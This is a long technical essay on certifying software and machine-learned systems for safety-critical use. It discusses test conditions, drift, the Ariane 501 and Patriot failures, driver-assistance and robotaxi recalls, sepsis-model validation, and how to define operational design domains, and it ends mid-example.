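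Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, uses the analogy of a company that sells coins for tossing. The company tests them indoors, in summer, during office hours. A customer who plans to toss them outside on a windy winter evening asks whether the results still apply. The company can reason that the time of day makes no difference, that temperature and humidity might, and that wind may well. It can then run more tests in wind. It can promise only that the results hold under the conditions of its tests, provided it has identified every condition that matters.

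Daniels and Tudor object to failure rates for software. In their example, a leap-year program started on 1 March 2016 would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by 28 February 2020, and would have failed the next day. Ladkin replies that the date is an input, so nobody should have been confident about a date the tests had not included. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *Letter to the Editor*, call leaving out that date a textbook mistake and no reason to give up statistics. They note that the software-based primary protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear plant was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, and that statistical testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence.

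The critics are right that a sample provides little evidence about kinds of input it left out. But testers have to know that an input, such as the date, matters before they can make sure the sample covers it. A reactor protection system has few inputs and decades of experience behind it, so engineers can list them. The maker of a camera system needs a much longer list, which will probably be incomplete.

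Simulation is the closest thing software has to an accelerated test, and it saves time by removing the wait between inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days are enough to check a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours. Flight controls receive ten inputs a second, so testing them at that speed saves no time. With today's faster computers, a company might run 10,000 simulators, each a thousand times faster than real time, and reach 10¹⁰ simulated hours in 1,000 hours, which is how long the chip test takes.

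Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that faster computers have made very extensive testing feasible. The value of that testing is then limited by how far the test equipment can be trusted, including the part that judges whether each answer is correct. A simulator also produces only the kinds of conditions its designers included. Ten billion hours of simulated driving in unrealistic fog provide little evidence about driving in real fog. Heating a chip in an oven ages it, but simulation only gives a program more inputs, which will include next year's traffic only if someone has predicted it.

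Testers can also speed up testing by simulating fog a hundred times more often than it occurs, then correcting for this with the formula above. This saves a lot of time when they know which conditions are dangerous, but it doesn't help with dangers they haven't thought of.

### The dispute over whether software can fail

Engineers disagree about whether software can be said to fail. Holloway (2015), a NASA engineer, wrote in *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*, a message to the System Safety mailing list, that the claim that software cannot fail is coherent and correct if "fail" means "wear out". Software that handles a sequence of inputs properly one day will not mishandle the same sequence the next day in an identical environment. He added that this may hold strictly only for deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same inputs and starting state.

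*Software Never Fails* defines a failure as an event in which a component stops doing what its designers made it to do. A fan blade that breaks off has failed, and so has a memory chip that loses a bit to a cosmic ray. A design error is not a failure in this sense, because the design was wrong from the start. The essay examines ten well-known cases in which people blamed software and finds a design error in each. It concludes that engineers who look only for broken parts will miss accidents in which every part works as designed.

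That conclusion is sound, but it does not depend on the essay's wording, which requires calling unwanted bugs "emergent features" of the design and stretches the meaning of "feature" a good deal. The essay does make the practical point that if certain conditions always trigger an error, engineers can find those conditions and keep the system away from them instead of accepting the error as bad luck.

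In 2020 Holloway told the list that he considered the term "software reliability" meaningless at best, because "reliability" suggests randomness or decay. Thomas (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, replied that software does degrade in its operating environment. Software that is fit for its purpose one year may not be the next. Failure rates rise as attackers discover and share weaknesses. Programmers correcting known errors can also damage the program's structure and introduce new errors, which Thomas had seen happen gradually to major systems.

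Both men can be right, because Holloway assumes a fixed environment and Thomas does not. Thomas's first two processes change the program's environment, and in the third, people change the program itself. In *What do we know about software reliability?*, Jackson similarly says that software has meaning only together with the part of the physical world it is supposed to govern.

Holloway's position implies that a certifier gains no evidence by repeating a test on deterministic software with the same inputs and starting state. Thomas's position implies that a certificate can go out of date even if nobody has changed the product.

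### Learned models and drift

A learned model has most of the properties of ordinary code. It consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and instructions for combining them with an input. Training sets the weights, which do not wear out and in most products stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. Every copy has the same weights, so if one self-driving car's model misses a pedestrian in haze, every car with that version will miss a similar pedestrian in similar haze. Models from different companies may also fail in the same conditions, since pictures that are hard for one are probably hard for another.

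Holloway's exception for non-deterministic software applies to many language models because their output is partly random. The same request can succeed on one run and fail on the next, so a tester has to repeat it many times to estimate the probability of failure, which still does not change with the software's age.

Unlike a counter's errors, however, a model's errors can grow gradually. A neural network adds up many weighted signals, so its score for "pedestrian" tends to change little by little as a picture loses contrast. Suppose the car brakes whenever the score is above 0.5. One pedestrian might score 0.95 in clear air, 0.7 in light haze and 0.45 in thicker haze, so the car would suddenly stop reacting at some point between light and thicker haze. Another pedestrian, in darker clothes, would drop below 0.5 sooner. Because pedestrians drop below 0.5 at different levels of haze, the share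 of misses over thousands of pictures rises smoothly as the haze thickens.

Operating conditions can sometimes be ordered by how severely they affect a learned model, and testers can then look for the point at which performance falls off. They have to establish that order by testing, though, because an attacker may find a change that is too small for a person to notice but changes the model's score a lot. An order that holds for haze also may not hold for glare.

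A fixed model can get worse over the years because the world changes around it. Engineers call this drift. At time t, let q(x, t) be how often situation x occurs, and e(x, t) the probability that the model's answer to it is wrong. The overall error rate is then

E(t) = the sum over all x of q(x, t) × e(x, t)

In data drift, q changes. A braking model trained before electric scooters were common may often misjudge their riders, who stand like pedestrians but move like cyclists. As scooters spread, the model's error rate rises a little every year, which looks just like wear to the owner. In concept drift, e changes because the right answer to the same input has changed. A bank's fraud detector may treat a certain pattern of payments as honest. Once criminals learn to copy the pattern, that answer is wrong much more often.

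Installing a new motor of the same type restores the performance lost to wear, but a fresh copy of a drifting model is just as bad as the old one. The pace of drift is also much harder to predict. A nuclear operator can calculate a motor's qualified life from its temperature and activation energy, but no physical constant governs how quickly scooters spread, and a change in the law can make a model's answers wrong overnight. A certificate for a model could still have an expiry date, but whoever set it would rely on judgement and measurements from use.

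Retraining can correct for drift, but it produces a different program that may have new latent faults. Under the conditions Daniels and Tudor list for statistical testing, any change to the software restarts the count of failure-free hours, unless the developer can justify keeping the earlier evidence. A model that needs retraining every few months may therefore never build up a long record of failure-free operation.

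Physical decay still affects AI systems through their hardware. As a camera ages, its lens gets scratched, its mounting shifts and its sensor gets noisier. The model stays the same, but its inputs become less like its training data. A laboratory could age the camera in a chamber, take pictures with it and run the model on them. It would have to do this at several stages of ageing, because a slightly damaged lens may be more dangerous than a badly damaged one.

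Memory errors can also change the model's input, as when a cosmic ray flips a bit in a stored picture, but one wrong pixel rarely matters. A flipped bit in a stored weight is more serious because it changes the model itself and affects how it processes every later input. The effect depends on which bit flips. In the common 32-bit format for numbers, flipping the lowest bit of 0.5 changes it by less than one part in a million, while flipping the highest bit of its exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Error-correcting memory uses extra bits to repair most such errors, and reloading the weights from an intact copy removes the rest.

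## Failures in service: accident reports and field studies

Accident investigators can often trace a failure to a condition nobody had tested. But they study only systems that failed, so their reports give no failure rate. Field studies also record successes and can give a rate, but only for conditions that arose during the study.

Accident reports also invite hindsight bias, because almost any cause looks obvious once an investigator has found it. Evidence from before the accident that someone knew about a condition is a fairer guide to whether it was foreseeable, and such evidence exists for most of the cases below.

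### Ariane 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the report of an independent inquiry board, traced the accident to software that had worked well on the earlier Ariane 4.

The software ran in the inertial reference system, a unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The rocket carried two units with identical hardware and software, so that one could take over if the other broke. Before launch, an alignment function in each unit worked out which way was down and which way was north. The function had no use after lift-off, but on Ariane 4 engineers let it run for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode. A countdown halted in its last seconds could then resume without a new alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. This was useful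 once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need the feature, but the project kept it, presumably because nobody wanted to change software that worked.

The failure then took five steps:

1. The alignment function calculated a value that depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value grew far larger than it ever had before.
2. The program converted the value from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The value was too large, and the conversion caused an error.
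3. The specification told the unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The backup unit shut down 36.7 seconds into the flight sequence, and the active unit about 0.05 seconds later.
4. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not happened.
5. The rocket turned to more than 20 degrees from its direction of travel, and the force of the air began to tear it apart. This triggered its self-destruct system.

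The shutdown in step 3 makes sense only for random hardware damage. Here the hardware in both units was healthy, but both had the same latent fault. Lions describes a culture in the Ariane programme of planning only for random hardware failures, and recommends that sensors keep sending their best estimates instead of stopping.

The programmers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected because the computer had a workload limit of 80%, and because they believed these were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against trajectory data. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification.

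The supplier rigorously tested the unit for environmental factors, going beyond the conditions expected on Ariane 5. The unit therefore passed a test similar to the harshest-conditions tests used for nuclear equipment. But nobody tested it on the rocket's planned flight path. Lions explains that a ground test with simulated acceleration signals and a turntable was feasible and would have exposed the fault.

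Simulations of the whole flight could also have revealed it, but they used software models in place of the real units. The project team had planned to include the units but decided against it in 1992, partly because the team regarded them as fully qualified and partly because the test signals would not be precise enough. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid, but considered it better to give up some precision than to leave the units out. After the accident, engineers ran the real software with the real trajectory and reproduced the failure.

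The trajectory was that of a normal flight, and its designers knew it in advance. A foreseeable-conditions rule would therefore have required the missing test. A declared-domain rule might have worked even without a test, if it had made the supplier state the highest horizontal velocity the software could handle. Anyone comparing that figure with the flight plan would have seen the mismatch. The board wanted such declarations to be mandatory for mission-critical devices. A harshest-conditions rule would have helped only if "harsh" covered large input values as well as heat and vibration.

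Neither rule would have guaranteed success. Reviewers on a project of this size handle thousands of potential failures, and Lions acknowledges that design errors like this one are not easy to detect.

### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. A Patriot air-defence battery protecting the air base there did not fire at the missile. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report from the US Congress's audit agency, explains why.

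Engineers had designed the Patriot for use in Europe, where it was supposed to move often, run for only a few hours at each site, and defend against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. In Saudi Arabia and Israel, the army generally put batteries in permanent positions to stop missiles that flew at about five times the speed of sound.

When the Patriot's radar detects a possible missile, the computer predicts where it will appear next and looks only in that area, called the range gate. The prediction depends on the target's speed and the time. The computer counted time in tenths of a second, then converted the count to seconds using 24-bit arithmetic. One tenth has no exact binary form, so each conversion was slightly wrong, by about one part in a million. The range gate's shift away from the target is approximately

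shift = v × ε × t

where v is the target's speed, t the time since the computer started, and ε about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷. GAO's figures, which correspond to a target moving at about 2,000 metres a second, show how the error grew.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
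| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The same formula gives a shift of only about nine metres for an aircraft at twice the speed of sound and a computer that had run for four hours. The flaw was therefore nearly harmless in the conditions the Patriot was built for. The new use raised both the target's speed and the computer's running time, and the shift is proportional to the product of the two.

On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the army received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to time, and the system loses a Scud when the shift reaches 50%, which would take about 20 hours. Army officials didn't do this calculation. They thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed that other users were not running the system for eight hours or more at a time.

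Army officials corrected the Patriot software and released the new version on 16 February 1991. On 21 February, they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not say how many hours was too long. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock and taken 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

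A declared-domain rule would have helped only if the declaration had included a numerical limit and reached the soldiers running the battery. "A few hours at one location" was a design assumption that nobody had turned into an operating limit. A designer thinking about a mobile war in Europe perhaps could not have foreseen long running, but it was easy to predict once the army had placed batteries permanently around airfields and cities, and by 11 February there was data. A certificate issued for the original use would have needed a new review when the use changed.

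The harshest-conditions rule works well in this case because running longer is always worse, just as more heat is always worse for a motor. The army ran an endurance test after the attack.

### Driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

One case that is still open closely resembles the braking system that fails in fog. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. FSD detects the road with cameras alone. Tesla began moving away from radar in mid-2021 and added a degradation detection system, which is software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. This is a runtime monitor, a separate check during use that conditions are still acceptable.

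NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) summarises the first stage of the agency's investigation, which ran from October 2024 to March 2026. NHTSA identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, Tesla's FSD either did not detect that glare or something in the air was impairing the cameras, or alerted the driver only just before impact. In further crashes the agency found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

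Tesla began work on an improved detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the agency. According to the company's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

NHTSA has not concluded that the system is defective. It moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). In July, NHTSA asked Tesla how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and which kinds of poor visibility the system cannot recognise at all (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). A certifier applying a declared-domain rule would want the same information before the product went on sale.

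These conditions were foreseeable. Glare, fog and airborne dust are "relatively common", according to the information request, and a company that builds a detector for poor visibility clearly expects its cars to encounter it. Limiting the declared domain to clear weather would not have solved the problem, because the system seems to have failed to notice that visibility had changed. A foreseeable-conditions rule would have required tests in ordinary glare and dust. A test in only the thickest fog might have missed the problem, as in the earlier example of thin haze.

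### Robotaxis in floods and roadworks

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. When it finds a safety defect in its software, US law treats the repair as a recall, even though the company owns all the cars and can update them remotely. Its filings describe the defects in some detail.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. Waymo's report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), says the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Floodwater then washed it off the road, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. The perception software had worked at least in part, and the error was in driving on after detecting the water.

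The defect affected higher-speed roads, so a test on a flooded side street might have missed it. As an immediate remedy, Waymo narrowed the operating conditions. It used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from times and places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads.

This remedy soon proved too weak. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that a storm later in May flooded streets in Atlanta before the weather service had sent a flash-flood advisory. One of the newspaper's staff was in a Waymo that got stuck three times. It pulled over into a flooded car park, drove into a flooded road at normal speed, and then took the deeper of two lanes under a bridge. Waymo said that official alerts were only one of its sources of weather information, but it did not answer the newspaper's question about floods with no weather warning, such as one from a burst water main.

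The declared operating conditions therefore excluded dangerous floods, but cars still drove into floodwater because the company learned of it too late.

Waymo paused its service in five southern cities in May. It resumed in San Antonio in September after software updates that included floodwater detection, according to KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026). On 18 November, heavy rain flooded parts of the San Francisco Bay Area. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reports that one Waymo blocked a flooded junction and another sat disabled on a flooded road before the company suspended service there.

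The new software in the San Francisco cars may have worked as intended, since a car that stops at deep water is safer than one that drives in. But a car stopped in a junction can delay an ambulance. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports a similar problem in December 2025, when a power cut left Waymo's cars blocking streets in the same city. A standard that accepts stopping as a safe failure has to address the effects of many cars stopping at once.

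In Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith calls suspending service in storms the responsible short-term choice but argues that a robotaxi service must eventually work in bad weather, because people still need to travel in it.

Floods were foreseeable in all these cities. Waymo's cars could already detect water to some extent, and its first remedy added to restrictions it already had. Either a foreseeable-conditions rule or a harshest-conditions rule would probably have caught the original defect, if someone had tested floods on fast roads. Under either rule, testing would also have had to cover the weather controls, using a flood that arrived before its warning.

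Roadworks are even more ordinary. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 times in April and May 2026 when Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones. Six were in Phoenix, where cars drove past signs closing a ramp. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help the cars recognise closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding another hazard.

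Seven cars mistakenly steered between cones on the same day, which is the kind of joint failure to expect from identical copies of a program. A human driver might make the same mistake, but six others would be unlikely to make it that day unless the cones were badly placed.

Waymo updated all its driverless cars by the end of June. In November, California barred it from the state's freeways after more incidents in construction zones, and the company withdrew from freeways across the country. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo then issued another recall over closed freeway lanes and was still developing a remedy. Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from these events.

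A company that includes freeways in its declared operating domain has to expect roadworks on them, so even the declared-domain rule covers this condition. But roadworks are hard to test for because signs, cones, barriers, workers and temporary markings can appear in countless arrangements, and a car can handle most arrangements and still fail on one. A rule can require a developer to test in roadworks without specifying which arrangements are enough.

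An earlier Waymo recall was similar. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles recalled over collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. The agency cited seven such collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo told it of nine more, the last in December 2024. None caused an injury. When NHTSA began its inquiry, Waymo's internal safety process had already identified the problem and new software was in progress. Every affected car had received that software more than four months before the formal recall in May 2025. It "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions.

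One Waymo case looks closer to a true surprise. A second recall, in November 2026, followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions at a junction, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A competent developer would expect officers to direct traffic and objects to block the camera. It is harder to anticipate the second happening partway through the first, and the number of such combinations grows very quickly as the list of expected conditions gets longer.

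### Severe conditions and ordinary ones

Most of these cases did not involve extreme conditions. Ariane 5 was on its planned path, and the cars encountered sun glare, road cones and chains. Only the floods and the Patriot's long running time would count as severe in the ordinary sense. This favours a rule based on foreseeable conditions over one that concentrates on extremes.

However, accident files exaggerate the danger of ordinary conditions relative to rare ones. A car encounters low sun on many mornings but a flash flood perhaps once in several years, so glare may cause more of the recorded crashes even if floods are far more dangerous per encounter. Companies also keep their systems out of the worst conditions. Texas Public Radio notes that Waymo and Tesla have concentrated on the warm southern states, and that Waymo's most northern service area is Denver. A lack of reports about robotaxis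 in deep snow is therefore weak evidence of how they would perform in it.

The accident reports also leave out foreseeable conditions that caused no trouble. Waymo's engineers have presumably prepared for thousands of situations that their cars then handled without incident. A standard based on foreseeable conditions would require evidence about all of them, and a regulator cannot tell from the reports how much of that work would be wasted.

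### From counts to rates

A failure rate needs a count of failures and a measure of exposure, such as kilometres driven or patients treated. Investigators usually have only the count. Nine crashes among millions of Teslas could be a very low rate or a high one, depending on how far people drove with FSD in glare, fog and dust. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would give a crash rate per mile of FSD use. A certifier would need the rate per mile of FSD use in poor visibility, which can't be calculated from those totals.

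Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period.

The problem matters most when a regulator wants to know whether a repair worked. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again while its red lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had finished installing the update that November. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that a year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, noting that most of the incidents came after it.

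The later incidents show that the update did not eliminate the problem, but it may still have reduced it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet had 20 incidents in the three months before a repair and 30 in the twelve months after it, and that the fleet was twice as large in the later period. Exposure was then eight times as high after the repair, so the incident rate fell by about 81% even though most of the incidents came later. A regulator might still reasonably find that reduction too small for a rule about stopping for schoolchildren.

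Companies have exposure data and publish favourable results from it. Waymo says its cars have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Such a comparison can be fair for the roads and weather in which the cars operate. But Waymo suspends service in some storms, while many people keep driving. If the human figures include crashes in those storms, the comparison overstates the robotaxis' advantage. Either way, it provides no evidence of how the robotaxis would drive in such storms.

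Tesla says on its website that its driverless taxis have caused no injuries since their launch in mid-2025. Most of the driving behind this claim is probably recent, because Tesla's registered driverless fleet in Texas grew from 42 cars in May 2026 to more than 1,500 in November, according to Texas Public Radio. All of the driving took place in Texas and Florida.

### Medical models in other hospitals and later years

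Hospital data can give more reliable failure rates than road data, because hospitals record what happened to every patient, including those for whom a model raised no alarm. In an external validation, researchers test a finished model on patients from an institution that did not help build it.

Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records software, sold hospitals across the United States a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. They measured how often the model scored a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would achieve 50%. Epic had reported between 76% and 83%,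 but the researchers found 63%.

The model performed worse in practice than that figure suggests. About 66 of every 1,000 hospital stays involved sepsis. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model raised an alarm in about 181 of the 1,000 stays. Only 22 of those involved sepsis, so the model missed the other 44 cases.

Use in a new hospital is among the most foreseeable conditions for a product sold to hospitals everywhere. A test-environment rule would have allowed Epic to rely on its own figures, but a declared-domain rule would have required evidence from a range of hospitals. The study covers one medical centre and an old version of the model, so it does not measure performance at other hospitals or with Epic's current version. Part of the gap between Epic's figures and the study's may also come from different definitions of sepsis and its time of onset. A certificate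 for a medical model would have to specify those definitions before anyone could compare results.

Performance can also shift within the same hospitals as patients and treatments change. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration Drift in Regression and Machine Learning Models for Acute Kidney Injury*, built seven models to predict sudden kidney damage in patients at US veterans' hospitals. They then tested the unchanged models on patients from each of the next nine years.

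The models still ranked patients by risk about as well as before, but their calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, got worse. All seven increasingly overestimated risk, though a neural network and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, deteriorated less than the simpler statistical models.

A hospital that checked only how the model ranked patients would have seen no decline. Errors in the predicted risks matter when doctors act on a fixed threshold. If a hospital orders extra tests for everyone with a predicted risk above 10%, and the model now gives 12% to patients whose true risk is 7%, it will test many people unnecessarily. Recalibrating the scores against actual outcomes can often correct this without retraining the whole model, but the hospital needs to keep collecting those outcomes.

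Collecting reliable outcome data becomes harder once doctors use the model. If an alarm leads a doctor to treat a patient early and the patient never develops the condition, the records show a false alarm. A useful model can therefore appear to get worse because doctors respond to it. Davis and colleagues avoided this problem by using past records of patients whose doctors had not seen the predictions. A hospital monitoring a model in daily use would need another comparison, such as a period in which the model runs without showing its alarms to staff.

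## Writing down the conditions a certificate covers

Written limits on horizontal velocity and running time might have prevented the Ariane and Patriot failures. An operational design domain (ODD) is a collection of such limits.

### Attributes, ranges and exclusions

Engineers usually start by listing attributes, such as weather, lighting, location, traffic and sensor condition. They give each one a range, then rule out combinations that make the system unsafe even though every value is within its range. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) calls the attributes and ranges the taxonomy, and the relations between them the ontology. It describes some of these relations as almost impossible to define in advance, for example when they depend on the weather.

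Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance*, built a domain for a self-parking car. They first listed the abilities the car needs, such as detecting an obstacle, and the conditions each ability depends on. They then took a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian hidden behind an object, and drew a fault tree, a diagram of the events that can combine to cause it. They used each basic event to identify something measurable. For fog, they used five bands of visibility, with boundaries at 1,610, 805, 244 and 60 metres.

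The same steps might produce the following domain for the braking system. The limits are invented.

| Attribute | Allowed range | Excluded combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | Visibility above 150 m | Visibility below 250 m at more than 50 km/h |
| Rain and snow | Up to 0.75 cm of rain an hour, no falling snow | Any rain at night at more than 60 km/h |
| Light | Full daylight down to 0.2 lux | Low sun ahead of the car on a wet road |
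| Place | Paved public roads | Unlit roads at night at more than 60 km/h |
| Traffic | Adults, children and cyclists | People stepping out from behind parked cars at more than 40 km/h |
| Speed | 10 to 80 km/h | The lower limits in the rows above |
| Lens | At least 90% clear | Any dirt when the sun shines on the lens |

Each exclusion makes the system easier to certify and less useful. A driver can't predict when someone will step out from behind a parked car, and this is one of the situations where buyers most want the brakes to work.

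The last column is also the hardest to fill in. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance used a decision tree, which splits the data by one attribute after another, to learn exclusions from simulated trips. An engineer needs to check their published rules because some conflict. One excludes speeds above about 44 km/h, while another accepts speeds above about 57 km/h in some of the same conditions.

### Covering pairs and triples

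A domain with ten attributes at five levels each has 9,765,625 (5¹⁰) combinations. At one minute per test, a laboratory working day and night would need almost 19 years to test them all.

Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests by covering every pair of levels instead of every full combination. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations of levels, which makes 1,125 pairs of levels to cover. One test covers 45 of them, and a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover them all. Covering every triple means covering 15,000 combinations of levels, which takes a few hundred tests. Engineers call such a set of tests a covering array. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several programs that generate them. The tests must also exclude impossible combinations, such as a snowstorm at 30 °C.

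Pairs are a sensible place to start because driving failures often come from an interaction between the surroundings and someone's behaviour, as *WM-Cov* (2026) notes. Random driving is a poor way to find these interactions. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) points out that random routes are unlikely to cover even a map's roundabouts properly.

But a system might fail only when it is dark, the road is wet and the pedestrian wears black. Fifty tests contain at most 6,000 of the 15,000 triples, so a set designed for pairs could easily miss this one. The choice of levels also matters, because a test at 100 metres' visibility represents the whole band from 60 to 244 metres only if the system behaves similarly throughout it. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) therefore adds tests at both ends of each band.

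A covering array also can't provide a failure rate. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) notes that earlier work used combinatorial testing and expert judgement to reduce the number of conditions but did not measure how well the tests represented them.

### Deriving the domain from recorded data

Recorded trips can supply combinations that experts would not think to list. Christensen and colleagues treat each recorded condition as a point, with one coordinate per attribute. They surround point i with a bell-shaped function αᵢ, which equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. A new condition x then gets the score

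α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × …

and counts as inside the domain if the score reaches a threshold. If two nearby records contribute 0.6 and 0.5 and the others contribute nothing, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

The bells are wide where records are dense and narrow around isolated records, so a single outlier adds little to the domain. To set the threshold, the engineer decides what share of valid conditions the domain may wrongly exclude, say 10%, and checks this on held-back records. If there are records of conditions known to lie outside the domain, the program shrinks the nearest bells until those records score below a chosen limit.

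The researchers tried this on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true domains they already knew. More than 99% of the test conditions that the method placed inside the domain belonged there. But with the threshold set for 10% wrongful exclusions, the method included only 59% of the valid test conditions for one part and 46% for the other, because the recorded flights missed much of the domain.

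A simpler method, the convex hull, draws a boundary around all the records and includes any gaps between them. When the researchers removed a region from the data, the hull wrongly accepted 55% of the points in it. Their own method accepted 4%, and about 0.5% after they marked the region as outside.

The method is cautious where data is scarce, but its boundary marks the conditions a system has operated in, which may differ from those in which it is safe. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe conditions stay inside the domain if they appear in the records. If a carmaker recorded a winter of driving in thin haze, haze would be in the domain even if the camera kept missing pedestrians in it. The researchers also did not test how the method performs when conditions change between development and use. They recommend it as a supplement to expert work.

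### Giving each condition a probability

A boundary does not include an operational profile, which testers need to estimate a failure rate. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Both results are correct for their samples, but Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%.

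Wiesbrock proposes that the definition of the domain include how often each combination of conditions occurs. A full table of probabilities for the ten attributes would need almost ten million entries, which nobody could maintain. Instead, engineers state how often each value occurs on its own and describe the main dependencies with simple functions, for example that fewer people walk when it rains. An algorithm then computes a complete distribution that fits both. Ideally, engineers keep dividing the conditions into finer classes until the failure rate within each class is about the same, though Wiesbrock admits this is hardly possible to do systematically.

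Testers can then draw cases at random from the distribution and calculate how many they need. Suppose they want to show that the braking system misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000, and its true miss rate is half that. If they accept a 5% risk of wrongly passing a bad system and a 5% risk of wrongly failing this one, Wiesbrock's formula gives about 31,500 tests.

If fog makes up 1% of encounters with pedestrians, only about 315 of those tests would take place in fog, and a system could do badly in them but still have a good average. Wiesbrock discusses the same problem with people on railway tracks. A detector might miss one light-skinned person in ten billion and one dark-skinned person in 50 million, yet come very close to meeting an average limit of one in 100 million. The remedy is to set a separate limit for each group and draw enough tests from each. A certifier could do the same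 for fog.

Wiesbrock criticises combinatorial testing because its results do not reflect how often each condition occurs. That is a good reason not to calculate a failure rate from a covering array. But covering arrays can still find failures in combinations that random sampling would rarely reach, so a careful maker would probably use both methods.

### From a safety target to a required accuracy

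Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, starts with the harm a system may cause and works out from that how accurate its model must be. Pai's example is a camera system that warns pilots when their aircraft is taxiing towards a No Entry sign.

1. The safety assessment allows the warning to malfunction at most once in 1,000 flight hours. The limit is fairly loose because the pilots are also watching for signs.
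2. A fault tree divides this allowance among the system's parts. After adjusting for the number of signs an average flight passes, Pai allows a missed sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations.
3. The camera takes 12 pictures while there is still time to stop. The system confirms a sign if the model detects it in at least six of them, so seven misses cause a failure.
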